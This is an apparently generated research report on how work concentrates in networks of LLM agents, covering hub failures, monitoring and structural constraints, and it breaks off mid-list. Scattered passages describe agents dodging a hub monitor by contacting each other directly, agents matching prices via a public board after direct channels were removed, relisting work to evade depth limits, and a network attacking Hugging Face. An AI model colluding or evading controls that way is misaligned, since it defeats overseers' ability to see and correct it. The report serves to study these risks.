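Li tried to separate agents acting on their own from those prompted by people. By default, Moltbook agents wake up on a schedule, every four hours or more, so their posts should be evenly spaced. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1. Li interprets the first group as autonomous and the second as human-influenced. The other 29.9% were unclear.

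Timing doesn't reliably show whether a person is operating an account, since an agent can post irregularly for technical reasons and a person can schedule spam. Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, which is consistent with people operating them. However, Li also reports a high share of regular accounts over the first few days and attributes this to their needing no manual reconfiguration, which contradicts the reasoning behind the check. The 54.8% is therefore better treated as a rough sign of heavy human involvement than as a measurement.

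The evidence of manipulation is stronger. Four accounts wrote about 32% of all comments in Li's initial data, nearly all of them on February 5. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. A network map from that week would show the four accounts as very active hubs, but a script probably generated their activity.

Lu and colleagues flagged 66.1% of agents for at least one sign of coordinated activity, such as duplicate content. Removing these agents lowered the Gini coefficient only from 0.86 to 0.78, so obvious manipulation does not explain most of the inequality. They also report that 35.2% of the agents with profiles had a verified X account, and that this human presence did not make discussions more balanced. An X account identifies an agent's owner but does not show whether the owner or the agent wrote the posts.

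Even an agent that posts without prompting may be following its owner's plan. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and some owners give their agents much more freedom than others. If an agent becomes a hub because its owner instructed it to comment on every new post, the owner planned the commenting but not the resulting network structure. Researchers would need those files as well as the public posts to tell how much of the structure the agents created themselves.

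## How a concentrated network fails

When the main coordinators of the July 2026 network stopped running, its attack on Hugging Face slowed sharply. Losing hubs is the most visible way for a concentrated network to fail, but hubs can also become overloaded, pass on distorted instructions or all make the same mistake. These failures need different remedies. For example, a spare hub helps after a crash, but not if it makes the same mistake as the original.

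### Overload

Suppose tasks reach a hub at random times, λ per minute on average, and the hub works through them one at a time, with a capacity of μ per minute. In the simplest model of a queue, where the time needed for each task also varies at random, the average time from a task's arrival to its completion is:

time = 1 / (μ − λ)

A hub that can handle 10 tasks per minute spends six seconds on the average task. If 8 tasks arrive per minute, the average task takes half a minute to come back, and if 9.5 arrive, it takes two minutes. Increasing the workload by less than a fifth therefore quadruples the average turnaround time, even though the hub is still keeping up. Above 10 arrivals per minute, the queue grows without limit.

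Agents' requests often don't arrive at random. *Towards Traffic Modelling of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found, in tests with one model and one type of task, that the coordination structure affected the timing of calls to the language model, and that a star produced bursts. For example, if a hub's 20 workers all report back at once every two and a half minutes, the hub still receives an average of 8 reports per minute. But if it takes six seconds to handle each report, the average report takes 63 seconds, including the wait, which is about twice as long as with random arrivals.

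A second copy of the hub would cut the two-minute delay to about eight seconds if both copies took tasks from the same queue. The copies must also be able to share the information they need, and other agents must notice the delay. *INFRAMIND* (2026) points out that a model that is fast on its own can become the slowest choice once its queue fills, so agents that choose a hub by its usual speed will keep adding to the queue.

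A hub's context can also fill up before the hub runs out of time. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) argues that centrally run systems fail mainly because the agent that plans and assigns the work loses its overview of a long task, rather than because the agents lack the right tools. Replacing the hub with an identical copy that has the same overfull context would not fix this.

### Losing a hub

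Whether a network holds together after losing agents depends on how its links are distributed. The mathematicians Michael Molloy and Bruce Reed found a condition for large networks that are random except for each agent's number of links, k. Such a network has a connected cluster containing a sizable share of all agents if:

⟨k²⟩ / ⟨k⟩ > 2

The angle brackets stand for averages over all agents. The ratio, often written κ, is the average number of links held by an agent at the end of a randomly chosen link. One of those links connects the agent to the cluster, and the cluster keeps growing only if such agents have, on average, more than one other link.

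Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, used this condition to calculate what share of agents must fail at random before the large cluster disappears:

threshold = 1 − 1 / (κ − 1)

If agents have four links on average, placed purely at random, κ is 5 and the threshold is 75%. If instead 99% of agents have two links each and the other 1% are hubs with 202 each, the average is still four, but κ rises to 103 and the threshold to 99%. Random failures mostly hit agents with few links, and the rest of the network can stay connected without them. But removing only the hubs eliminates about half of the other agents' links and lowers κ to about 1.5, so the network falls apart after losing 1% of its agents.

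*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) showed this contrast in simulations with 10,000 nodes. In a network with hubs, removing 5% of the nodes at random hardly changed the average distance between the rest, while removing the best-connected 5% doubled it. The network broke into fragments after losing about 18% of its nodes, starting with the best-connected. The paper also reports that a network without hubs broke up after losing about 28% of its nodes at random. This conflicts with the 75% from the formula, so the results for distance are more reliable than those for fragmentation.

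Ordinary failures could be concentrated on hubs, as targeted attacks are, because a hub that handles most of the messages may also be the first agent to use up its token budget or hit a rate limit. However, these models don't include new links between survivors, and agents in a self-assembling network can look for a new coordinator, as those in the July network did.

The loss of one hub can also overload others. Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, modeled this by sending traffic between every pair of nodes along the shortest path. Each node could handle its normal load plus a fixed margin. When a node failed, its traffic took other routes, and any node pushed over its limit failed too. With a margin of 20%, removing one of the busiest nodes disconnected more than 3,000 of the 5,000 nodes. With a margin of only 5%, a network with hubs and an average of about three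 links per node shrank to less than a tenth of its size, while a network in which every node had exactly three links suffered no such cascade.

Although an overloaded node in this model fails permanently, an overloaded agent may only slow down. Slow hubs can still be a serious problem. Suppose several hubs each receive 8 tasks per minute, can handle 10, and divide the work equally if one of them fails. With six hubs, the remaining five would each receive 9.6 tasks per minute, and the average task would take two and a half minutes instead of half a minute. With five or fewer hubs to begin with, the remaining hubs could never catch up.

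### Distortion along a chain

Each handover can lose part of what the original request meant. If each one preserves the intent with probability 0.95, the probability that it survives five handovers is 0.95⁵, or 0.77, and for ten it is 0.60. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same formula with a loss of 3% per step, which gives a total loss of about 14% after five steps and 26% after ten.

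The formula assumes that every handover is equally risky, that errors are independent and that no agent corrects them. Independence is doubtful when the agents run on the same model, because a phrase that misleads one may also mislead the next. Corrections can make a large difference. If each later agent had a one-half chance of correcting a distortion, the intent would still be intact after five handovers with probability 0.91, and longer chains would hardly lower this. But an agent can correct a distortion only if it has the original request or some other way to discover the mistake.

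Wide spans of control limit this type of failure by reducing the number of handovers. If every coordinator has ten direct subordinates, a network of 111 agents needs only two handovers to reach the bottom, and the intent survives with probability 0.90. With two subordinates each, 127 agents need six handovers, and the probability falls to 0.74. However, the wider span gives each coordinator five times as many reports to handle.

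Missing information is especially easy to overlook. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) damaged messages between agents in an experiment with more than 29,000 runs. Of the task failures that followed a message with part of its content missing, 76.2% gave no immediate warning. But when the final handoff never arrived, every failure was noticeable at once.

### When hubs make the same mistake

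Extra hubs offer little protection against errors if they run on the same model, because one unusual input could mislead them all. Similarly, agents gain little by leaving a bad coordinator if all the others behave the same way.

A standard formula for averages shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of additional hubs. If the errors of n hubs all have the same correlation r with one another, averaging their estimates is only as accurate as averaging this many independent ones:

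n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

With a correlation of 0.5, ten hubs are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of hubs is worth more than two.

Using different models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models often give the same wrong answer, especially when they come from the same company or share an architecture. Two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, so replacing every hub with a better model could reduce errors but make the remaining ones more likely to coincide.

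When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In a test of 15 models, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

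### Faulty agents in chains, trees and flat groups

Experiments with faulty agents consistently find that chains are fragile, but their results for hierarchies conflict. Huang, Zhou and colleagues made one agent introduce subtle errors in each of six existing systems (*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, 2024, presented at ICML 2025). Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchies, 10.5% in flat groups and 23.7% in chains.

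Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' advantage to a higher-level agent that compares several versions of an answer. However, the faulty agent was always a subordinate, such as a debater, and never the top-level judge. One of the two flat systems had only two agents, so one faulty agent made up half the group. The systems also differed in their prompts and roles, and the models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are now old.

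Zhou and colleagues found almost the opposite. When they dropped, delayed or altered messages, flat groups completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for chains and 3.2% for hierarchies. But their "flat" group was a chain with one extra route, which took the worker's evidence directly to the agent that made the final decision. Their hierarchy had one supervisor and one worker, so the supervisor had no second answer to compare with the worker's.

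The spare route explains nearly all of the difference. The flat group's success rate was about 66 points higher than the others' when the final handoff failed to arrive, but the gap was less than one point when the fault came before the routes split. Five of the six faults in the main comparison hit the final handoff, which made the flat design look better than it would against a more even mix. When the researchers corrupted every route in a follow-up test, all 18 runs failed.

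Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, tested what happens when the agent in the middle is at fault. Groups of five agents judged, for example, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers replaced selected answers with a biased one, yes for every man and no for every woman, and counted how many of the later decisions changed. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, one of the most easily influenced models:

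| Structure | Corrupted agents | Later decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Star | Center | About 27% of the outer agents' decisions |
| Star | One to three of the four outer agents | Almost none of the center's final decisions |
| Star | All four outer agents | About 13.5% of the center's final decisions |
| Chain | First agent | About 25% of the next agent's decisions |
| Fully connected | Four of five | 12% on average |
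| Mesh (three neighbors each) | Four of five | 10% on average |

This helps reconcile the disagreement about hierarchies. A center that receives several independent answers can withstand a few bad ones, but a bad center misleads every agent that depends on it. Some changed decisions did not follow the bias, and one of the Gemma models tended to move away from it in chains.

Dense networks may have done well partly because every agent had all the facts and could judge for itself. When agents rely on one another for facts, their links can spread errors. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a single false claim. It ended up in the output of practically every agent in a star network and about 98% of those in a mesh.

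### Why responsibility gets harder to trace

After a failure, investigators need to identify the agent that caused it and the person who authorized the action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three reasons they may not find the cause. The record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to recognize, or there may be no decisive step because many reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. In that last case, better records would not help, and only the agents as a group could be held responsible.

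Records are more likely to be incomplete when a chain of handovers is longer. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses a third-party skill to call a service that returns sensitive data. The log includes B's call but not A's assignment of the task. If each handover independently has a 90% chance of leaving a usable record, investigators can reconstruct a full chain of five handovers only 59% of the time.

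Proof of authorization also gets lost as agents delegate to other agents. OAuth 2.0, a common standard for granting access to online services, works well when a user authorizes one agent directly. But *AI Identity* (2026) reported in April that no production system could prove which person had authorized an action three or four steps down a chain of agents.

Even with a perfect log, people can disagree about which agent caused a failure. Suppose agent A gives a vague instruction, B guesses what it means and C doesn't check the result. Any of the three could have prevented the failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failed run can have several plausible explanations, depending on what one thinks the agents should have done.

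Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" for long chains. At these points, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask a human for new authority. An agent can't pay damages, so its acceptance of liability would mean something only if a person or company had to pay them instead.

### Fewer places to watch

Hubs can make oversight easier, because much of the work passes through a few agents. In the eight-agent example used earlier to explain network measures, monitoring only B and F would reveal seven of the eight assignments. A hub can also check its workers' output, and *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models one that catches a fixed share of their errors. If ten workers each have a 5% chance of making an independent error, and any error ruins the result, the group fails 40% of the time. If the hub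 catches and corrects 80% of errors, this falls to about 10%.

The experimental evidence for better checking is weaker. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and structures. Using a measure based on the agents' logs, they found that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately, 7.8-fold when they discussed their work with one another and 4.4-fold under a central coordinator. But groups with a coordinator completed 46.3% of tasks, about the same as groups that held discussions (47.7%) and single agents (46.6%). Error amplification by itself did not significantly predict success once they controlled for other factors.

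Watching hubs helps an overseer more when the network is more concentrated. The most prominent coordinator in July 2026 sent about 10% of assignments, so a monitor that followed only this agent's assignments would have missed the rest. Agents that discover the monitoring could also avoid the hub and contact one another directly. If the monitor runs on the same model as the hub, it may well accept the same mistakes.

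## What can be predicted before a network forms

Before releasing a group of agents, a developer may want to predict whether a few of them will end up with most of the work, what shape the network will take (for example, one hub, several hubs or a deep hierarchy), and which agent will be at the top. A forecast can be nearly certain to be right about one of these and useless for another. Predicting that some agent will dominate is often much easier than predicting which one.

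### When concentration is predictable but the winner is not

*A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) describes a simple model of this difference, Pólya's urn. The urn starts with one red and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same color. In a task market, the balls could stand for the past jobs of two equally good agents, if each agent's chance of getting the next job is proportional to the number it has already had.

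After two new jobs, the chance that the first agent got both is 1/2 × 2/3, or one third. The chance that it got neither is also one third, which leaves one third for an even split. Every possible division is equally likely after any number of jobs. In the long run, the first agent's share settles at a value that can be anywhere between 0 and 100%. The leading agent gets 75% of the work on average, and each agent is equally likely to lead.

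With ten agents that start with one job each, the leader gets 29% of the work on average, and the effective number of agents is about 5.5. A developer could therefore expect the work to be substantially concentrated, but would have only a one-in-ten chance of guessing which agent will lead.

The first few jobs make the winner much easier to predict. If one of two agents gets eight of the first ten jobs, it has a 97% chance of ending up with more than half of the work. This is an example of path dependence, in which early chance events have lasting effects. Economists call the result lock-in. The effect is weaker if agents start with a longer record. If both begin with 100 past jobs instead of one, each will almost certainly end up with 40% to 60% of the work.

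A log of a single run can't show that the leading agent was just lucky. In Pólya's urn, the sequence of draws looks exactly as if one color had always been more likely by a fixed amount. An agent that got 75% of the jobs through early luck would therefore have the same kind of record as one that clients had always preferred because it did better work.

According to *The three faces of entropy for complex systems* (2017), stronger reinforcement leads to a winner-takes-all outcome, as it does for links in a growing network. But even if an agent with twice as many past jobs is four times as likely to get the next one, it is still 50/50 which of two equal agents will win.

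### Running the same network many times

A small change to the rule removes this randomness, at least in theory. In Friedman's urn, each draw also adds some balls of the other color. The share of red balls then always approaches one half, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the color drawn and only one of the other. Pemantle notes that many people find this counterintuitive.

But a network can approach the predicted outcome extremely slowly. If the ratio is ten to one, the number of draws has to grow about 45-fold before an early lead halves, on average. If the ratio is 1,000 to one, the number has to grow by a factor with 151 digits. Many real networks would therefore stop running long before they reached the predicted outcome.

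The mean-field model in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* assumes a single stable outcome, but comparing its forecasts with the average of 50 simulations can't test this assumption. If Pólya's urn started with one ball of each of two colors, the average share of either color over 50 runs would be close to one half, even though individual runs could settle at any share. The model also forecasts shares for types of agents rather than individual agents, so even a perfect forecast couldn't be used to identify the agent that will end up at the top.

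A better test would start the same network many times, with the same agents, tasks and rules, and compare the results. They should move closer together as the runs get longer if there is a single stable outcome, but will stay spread out if early luck decides the outcome. In Pólya's urn, the standard deviation of an agent's share stays at about 29 percentage points, compared with 5 points if a coin toss decided who got each of 100 jobs.

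Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, with words competing instead of agents. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two words and earned points if their words matched. Agents remembered their last five interactions. The researchers measured how likely a language model was to choose each word in all 1,365 possible memory states, then used these probabilities to simulate groups thousands of times.

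Chance events early in a run affected the outcome most in small groups. For one pair of words, GPT-4o agents settled on the same word in 59.9% of runs with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and almost 100% with 1,000. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

A single agent's initial preference did not reliably predict which word a group would settle on. Agents running on Llama 3.1 initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more usually settled on "gay". For "her" and "his", groups running on different models settled on different words even though the models had nearly identical initial preferences. A developer would have had to simulate the group to predict its choice.

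These results apply more directly to shared conventions than to leaders. A model can respond differently to the two words because their meanings differ. Identical agents have no such difference, so a larger network would not make it easier to predict which of them becomes the leader. But if one agent's card contained the word "manager", a large group might settle on that agent much more reliably than a small one.

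### How many agents can agree without a leader

A network can have a single top coordinator only if enough agents choose the same one. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested whether agents can agree when they have no reason to prefer either of two options. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

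Half of the agents started with each option. The software then picked one agent at a time, listed the others' current choices and asked the agent to choose again. Agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and nobody told them to agree. The chance that an agent chose the first option was close to:

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the difference between the numbers of agents that support the two options, divided by the size of the group. β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. Suppose 60% of the agents support the first option, so m is 0.2. If β is 1, the next agent chooses that option about 60% of the time, so the majority barely sustains itself. If β is 3, the next agent chooses it 77% of the time, and the majority grows. If β is below 1, majorities tend to shrink.

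Complete agreement requires a larger β in a larger group. When everyone agrees, an agent that chooses again still picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β). In a group of N agents, this produces fewer than one dissenter on average only if:

β > ½ ln N

To agree within a practical time, 50 agents need a β of at least 2.0, and 1,000 agents need about 3.5. But β usually fell as groups grew, so most models had a critical size above which agreement would take impractically long. This was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested.

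The critical size generally rose with a model's score on a test of general knowledge. A newer model doesn't necessarily have a larger critical size, since the GPT-4o version was a month newer than the GPT-4 Turbo version but had a much smaller one. All the models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers timed GPT-4 Turbo groups of 1,000 only once.

De Marzo and colleagues also simulated how disagreement breaks up a group. After an average of about ten turns per agent, any group that still disagreed split according to its members' choices. A group of 150 Llama agents kept splitting until the resulting groups were small enough to agree. If agents chose coordinators in this way, a developer could predict whether they would settle on one or several, but not which agents they would choose, because the options started out equal.

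Choosing a coordinator would be harder, because there are usually more than two candidates and the choice has consequences. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo describes the result as "a basic ingredient", not proof that agents can work together on complex tasks.

Larger groups were less able to agree in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, but more certain to choose a particular word in most of Flint and colleagues' simulations. Differences in the studies' rules probably explain these opposite effects. De Marzo and colleagues' agents read a list of everyone's choices, which grew with the group, while Flint and colleagues' agents remembered only five interactions regardless of group size. A forecast therefore has to account for what agents can observe as well as how many there are.

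How much computation a forecast needs also depends on what agents observe. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) replaced language-model agents with simple formulas fitted to a few hundred to a few thousand of a model's decisions, then simulated large groups on a laptop. When all agents respond to the same overall signal, such as a public ranking, the simulation's error falls with the square root of the number of agents, so quadrupling the number of agents halves the error. The error may not fall at all when agents respond only to their neighbors. A public leaderboard should therefore be easier to simulate than a network of private referrals.

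### Coordination or similar reactions

Agents can appear to coordinate when they are only reacting to the same information. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) developed a test based on information theory. It detects synergy, which is information that several agents provide together but none provides alone. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and a light goes on if the results match. Knowing one result doesn't help predict the light, but the two results together determine whether it goes on. Redundancy, by contrast, is information that each agent provides separately.

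In Riedl's experiment, ten agents each guessed a number, and the sum had to equal a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. They could not communicate and did not know the others' guesses or the size of the group. If all ten responded to "too low" by adding 10, the sum would rise by 100, so the group did better if some agents made large changes and others kept their guesses the same.

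One of the tests compares how well the group's error predicts its next error with how well the individual guesses do:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

V is the group's error, and Xₖ is how far agent k's guess is from an equal share of the target. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If S is positive, the group's error contains information about the future that the separate guesses don't account for. S can be negative even when agents coordinate, because the formula subtracts shared information once for each agent that provides it. Riedl therefore also measured synergy between pairs of agents directly.

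Riedl then compared the results with data shuffled in two ways. The first mixed up which agent made which guess, to test whether lasting roles mattered. The second shifted the agents' guesses in time relative to one another, which preserved each agent's habits but broke any coordination between them.

The main experiment had 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions: basic instructions, a different persona for each agent, and personas plus an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Riedl found signs of synergy in all three. The agents' roles were more distinct with personas, and most distinct with personas plus the instruction. The guesses of three agents together reliably predicted the group's next error only when the agents had the instruction.

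The evidence is strong only when all the groups are pooled. On the first test, only about 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Groups with the extra instruction did not succeed significantly more often. Success was associated with having both synergy and redundancy, which Riedl interprets as different contributions to a shared goal.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that researchers should use tests like Riedl's before calling a group more than the sum of its parts. For a developer, his test is more useful for comparing many trial runs than for checking one live network. It needs a numerical measure of the group's progress, and it doesn't reveal which agent has authority. But it can detect coordination among agents that exchange no messages, which would not appear in a delegation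 graph.

### From a few agents to a hundred

Most developers will test a small network before they run a large one. *AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) shows that extrapolating from small tests is risky. In this benchmark, agents had a limited number of rounds to solve a shared problem and could exchange messages only with their neighbors in a fixed network.

Two of the five tasks concern organization. In one, exactly one agent had to end up as the leader. In the other, agents had to choose coordinators so that every link had a coordinator at one end, with no unnecessary coordinators. These are some of the results for networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents combined:

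| Model | One leader | Set of coordinators | All five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 73% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96% | 40% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 50% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% | 16% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86% | 22% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19% | 8% | 26% |

Agreeing on one leader was much easier than dividing up responsibility for a network. Some groups agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out, and in others agents followed their own strategies without telling their neighbors. Agents also tended to accept what their neighbors told them, including mistakes.

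Grötschla and colleagues tested larger networks with only one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its success rate fell steadily from 20 agents to 100, where it was close to zero. Part of this decline comes from the scoring, which counted the whole network as failing if a single answer was wrong. If each agent independently got its part right 97% of the time, 4 agents would succeed in 89% of runs, 16 agents in 61% and 100 agents in only 5%. So 100 agents may still be able to organize despite the low score. The 1,200 agents in the July 2026 network developed coordinators without coming close to complete agreement.

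Newer models cope better with larger groups. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a computer game in a shared code repository. As groups grew, the share of proposed changes that made it into the game fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided this mainly by working on separate files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and completed most of their changes.

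Assigning roles or naming one agent CEO made little difference to these results, and all the games were bad. The choice of model seems to have affected how agents worked together more than the organization chart did, so a forecast based on one model may be wrong once the developer upgrades to a newer one.

### What a developer can forecast today

Whether work will concentrate is the easiest of the three questions to answer. A developer should expect a few agents to get most of the jobs if a registry ranks agents by past jobs, agents can take on unlimited work, and newcomers start without a reputation. The degree of concentration is harder to predict, because it depends on how strongly the language model is biased toward agents that are already prominent.

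A developer can partly predict a network's shape from its rules. For example, spawning produces a tree, and a shortage of attention gives agents a reason to form a hub. But only one of six models regularly formed hubs under the same reading limit, and formulas for the size of accountable groups did not predict the sizes that formed in simulations. For now, a developer has to find out the shape by running tests with the same model, prompts and tools that the real network will use.

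A developer can predict which agent will end up at the top only if the agents differ in a way that affects the others' choices, such as their model, role, budget or time of arrival. To test for such a difference, the developer could run the network 30 times. If ten agents have equal chances, each should lead in about three runs, so an agent that leads in 12 almost certainly has an advantage. Swapping names, starting times and models between agents, changing only one of these at a time, would show where the advantage comes from.

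Thirty runs are too few to rule out rare outcomes. If none of them produces a single dominant coordinator, the true probability of one emerging could still be almost 10%. The runs also need to be long enough for early leads to grow or disappear.

### Early signs of concentration

Once the network is running, its early history provides information that no advance forecast could. Several changes would be worth monitoring:

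- The effective number of assigners falls steadily, even though the number of active agents does not.
- New agents send their first requests to the same agent, without comparing it with others.
- Agents reject one agent's assignments less and less often, or begin to ask for its permission.
- One agent collects notes, credentials or access that the others no longer have.

The last two come closer to showing authority than message counts do. In July 2026, for example, a monitor could have noticed the founder's handover before the successor had sent hundreds of assignments.

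An early lead can also be due to chance. If a coin toss decides which of two agents gets each job, one of them will still get at least eight of the first ten about 11% of the time. The next jobs are more informative, because after an eight-to-two start the leader would get 75% of later jobs on average under Pólya's urn, but 50% under a coin toss. Even a real lead may not last if the work changes, as the successor's decline showed.

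Monitoring only messages and assignments would miss some coordination. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents that sold the same product kept matching prices to the penny after the researchers removed every direct channel between them. They did this through a public board that listed everyone's prices, so a developer would have had to compare the prices to notice.

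## Ways to constrain the structure

If a forecast or an early warning suggests that one agent will direct too much of the work, an operator can change the rules under which agents form links. Some rules limit the links directly, while others change which agents appear in a search, which agents hold a permission, or how easily an agent can leave. Researchers have proposed many more constraints than they have tested. Several constraints reduce one kind of concentration by creating another.

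### Caps on span and limits on depth

A cap on span of control limits how many agents one agent may directly assign work to. It should prevent overload and keep any one agent from assigning most of the tasks. *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (2025), on agents that search device software for vulnerabilities, describes how overload builds up in an orchestrator that spawns all the subagents and combines their results.

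The cost of a cap is a longer chain. If each agent directs at most s others, a hierarchy with d levels below the top has room for at most this many agents:

1 + s + s² + … + sᵈ

With a span of 10, two levels below the top hold 111 agents and three hold 1,111, so a network of 1,000 needs three. With a span of 5, four levels hold only 781, so it needs five. The last column of this table assumes that each handover preserves the intent of a request with probability 0.95:

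| Cap on span | Levels below the top | Agents that assign work | Agents cut off if one of the top agent's subordinates fails | Intent survives to the lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95% |
| 32 | 2 | 32 | about 30 | 90% |
| 10 | 3 | 100 | about 100 | 86% |
| 5 | 5 | 200 | about 200 | 77% |
| 2 | 9 | 500 | about 500 | 63% |

A tighter cap spreads assignments across more agents. With a span of 5, the top agent makes only 5 of the 999 assignments. Its instructions still reach everyone, but each direct subordinate has to relay them to a fifth of the network, which makes the second level a more serious bottleneck.

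In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues point out that the best number of subordinates per coordinator in human organizations depends on the goal, the field and how much reliability matters compared with cost. Critical work may justify many coordinators with few subordinates each, but routine work may not. A related test on agents, by He and colleagues, capped reading rights. The cap replaced hubs with relays, and the groups still depended on those relays.

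A depth limit caps the length of a delegation chain. It matters most where agents can spawn others freely, as in *Orchestral AI* (2026), a software framework in which subagents can call further subagents. The limit stops runaway chains and reduces distortion, but it makes the network wider. With only two levels of delegation, a network of 1,000 agents needs at least one coordinator that directs 32 or more agents.

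Limiting both depth and span restricts the size of the whole hierarchy. With three levels below the top agent and a span of 5, a hierarchy can't exceed 156 agents, so 1,000 agents would need at least seven separate hierarchies. This may be the most useful effect of using both limits, because no agent could reach the entire network, though someone would still have to settle conflicts between the hierarchies.

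Depth limits may seldom matter for simple work, since Dochkina's self-organized hierarchies averaged no more than two levels. They are also easy to get around unless the depth count carries over to new tasks created from the same work. Otherwise, an agent at the limit could list the remaining work in a registry as a new task, and the count would restart at zero.

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose limiting each agent's share of the work rather than its span. AgentCity is a design for an economy in which agents with different owners bid for tasks under rules stored on a blockchain. It limits the Herfindahl index H, adjusted for the number of competing agents n:

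(H − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n) ≤ 0.4

According to Ruan and Zhang, this formula keeps any agent from getting more than about 63% of tasks when at least 15 compete. That limit is very loose, since even with 1,000 competitors the effective number of agents could fall to 2.5. The formula also counts agents rather than owners, so an owner whose ten agents each did 9% of the tasks would easily pass despite controlling 90% of the work.

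### Permissions that shrink at each handover

Tomašev and colleagues recommend that an agent delegating part of a task pass on only the permissions needed for that part. They suggest doing this with "delegation capability tokens". For example, a token might let an agent read one project's Google Drive folder and do nothing else. The recipient could add restrictions before passing the token on, but could not remove any.

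Two further rules support this one. "Meta-permissions" determine which permissions an agent may grant, because an agent that uses a tool well may still be bad at judging who else should have it. If an agent's reputation suddenly drops, the system cancels active tokens along the whole chain.

Permissions that shrink with each delegation limit the damage that an agent at the end of a chain can do. They limit the agent at the top much less, because an agent must hold any permission that it passes down. If a coordinator's workers need access to email, payments and a database, the coordinator needs access to all three. An operator can avoid this by granting sensitive permissions directly to a worker when it needs them, which Tomašev and colleagues favor for high-stakes work.

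*Overlaying Governance* presents a version in which the range of accessible resources narrows along a chain, and supports it with formal proofs and an empirical evaluation. However, proofs about permissions do not extend to information. An agent that may read a confidential document can describe it in a message, and the restriction on the document does not apply to the description. Common standards also lacked the necessary features when Tomašev and colleagues reviewed them in February 2026. For instance, the Model Context Protocol had no built-in way to limit a caller to read-only use of a tool.

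### Registries that vary whom they show

A registry that ranks agents by past work helps the leaders stay ahead. To counter this, it could reserve some places in each search's results for agents that have done few jobs. Suppose it gives newcomers one place per search, there are 500 of them, and clients run 1,000 searches a day. Each newcomer then appears twice a day on average. If clients choose the newcomer in 2% of searches, the average wait for a first job is 25 days. One reserved place may therefore be too few to overcome the leaders' advantage quickly, although it would inconvenience clients little.

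If a registry reserves places for newcomers, owners can gain by listing many copies of the same agent. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) discusses a defense against a similar abuse, in which one person claims several shares of a common resource. Before receiving a share, an agent's controller would have to present proof of personhood, a credential showing that the controller is a unique human being. A registry could require the same credential for newcomers' places.

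Varying the results helps clients only if the leaders don't deserve their position. Zhang and Krishnamurthy found much the same when they weakened the advantage of central agents.

A different approach is to divide up the registry itself. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, propose three layers modeled on the internet's domain name system:

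- **Agent Root** keeps the list of trusted registries and announces when one loses its status.
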